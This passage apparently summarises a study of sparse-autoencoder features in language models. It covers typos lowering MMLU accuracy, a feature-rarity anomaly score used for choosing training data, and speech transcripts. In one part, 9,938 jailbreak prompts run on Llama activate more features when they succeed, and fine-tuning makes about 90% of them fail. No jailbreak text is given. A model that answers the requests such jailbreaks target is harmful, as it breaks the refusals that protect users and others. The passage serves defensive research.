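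Typos also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9% and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. The number of active features in Llama also rose. But the accuracies and feature counts are averages over all questions at each typo rate, so they don't show whether the questions that activated the most extra features were the ones Llama got wrong.

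For individual inputs, Suresh and colleagues combine the reconstruction error with how rare the active features are:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active there. At a strength of 1, a feature that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 to the score, and one that is active half the time adds nothing. On stories with typos in 20% of the words, this score was almost uncorrelated with both Mahalanobis distance and entropy ($|r| < 0.09$), so two reasonable measures of how unusual a text is can rank the same texts almost independently.

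The score was useful for choosing training data. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the top-scoring 30% of stories gave a loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on the bottom 10%. Choosing stories by Mahalanobis distance or entropy worked less well.

The clearest link to individual failures comes from jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 of them on Llama. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. Some difference is inevitable because the researchers chose these features for their correlation with success. But successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall, which doesn't depend on that choice.

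They then fine-tuned Llama so that successful jailbreaks produced feature strengths closer to those of unsuccessful ones. On new prompts, about 90% of the previously successful jailbreaks failed, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.09%. This suggests the features are connected to the failure, although the fine-tuning may also have changed other things.

A similar experiment with speech transcripts is harder to interpret. Suresh and colleagues trained Llama to give error-filled transcripts the same feature strengths as clean text. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean text. The gap between the two shrank by only about one point, so most of the improvement was not specific to unusual inputs.
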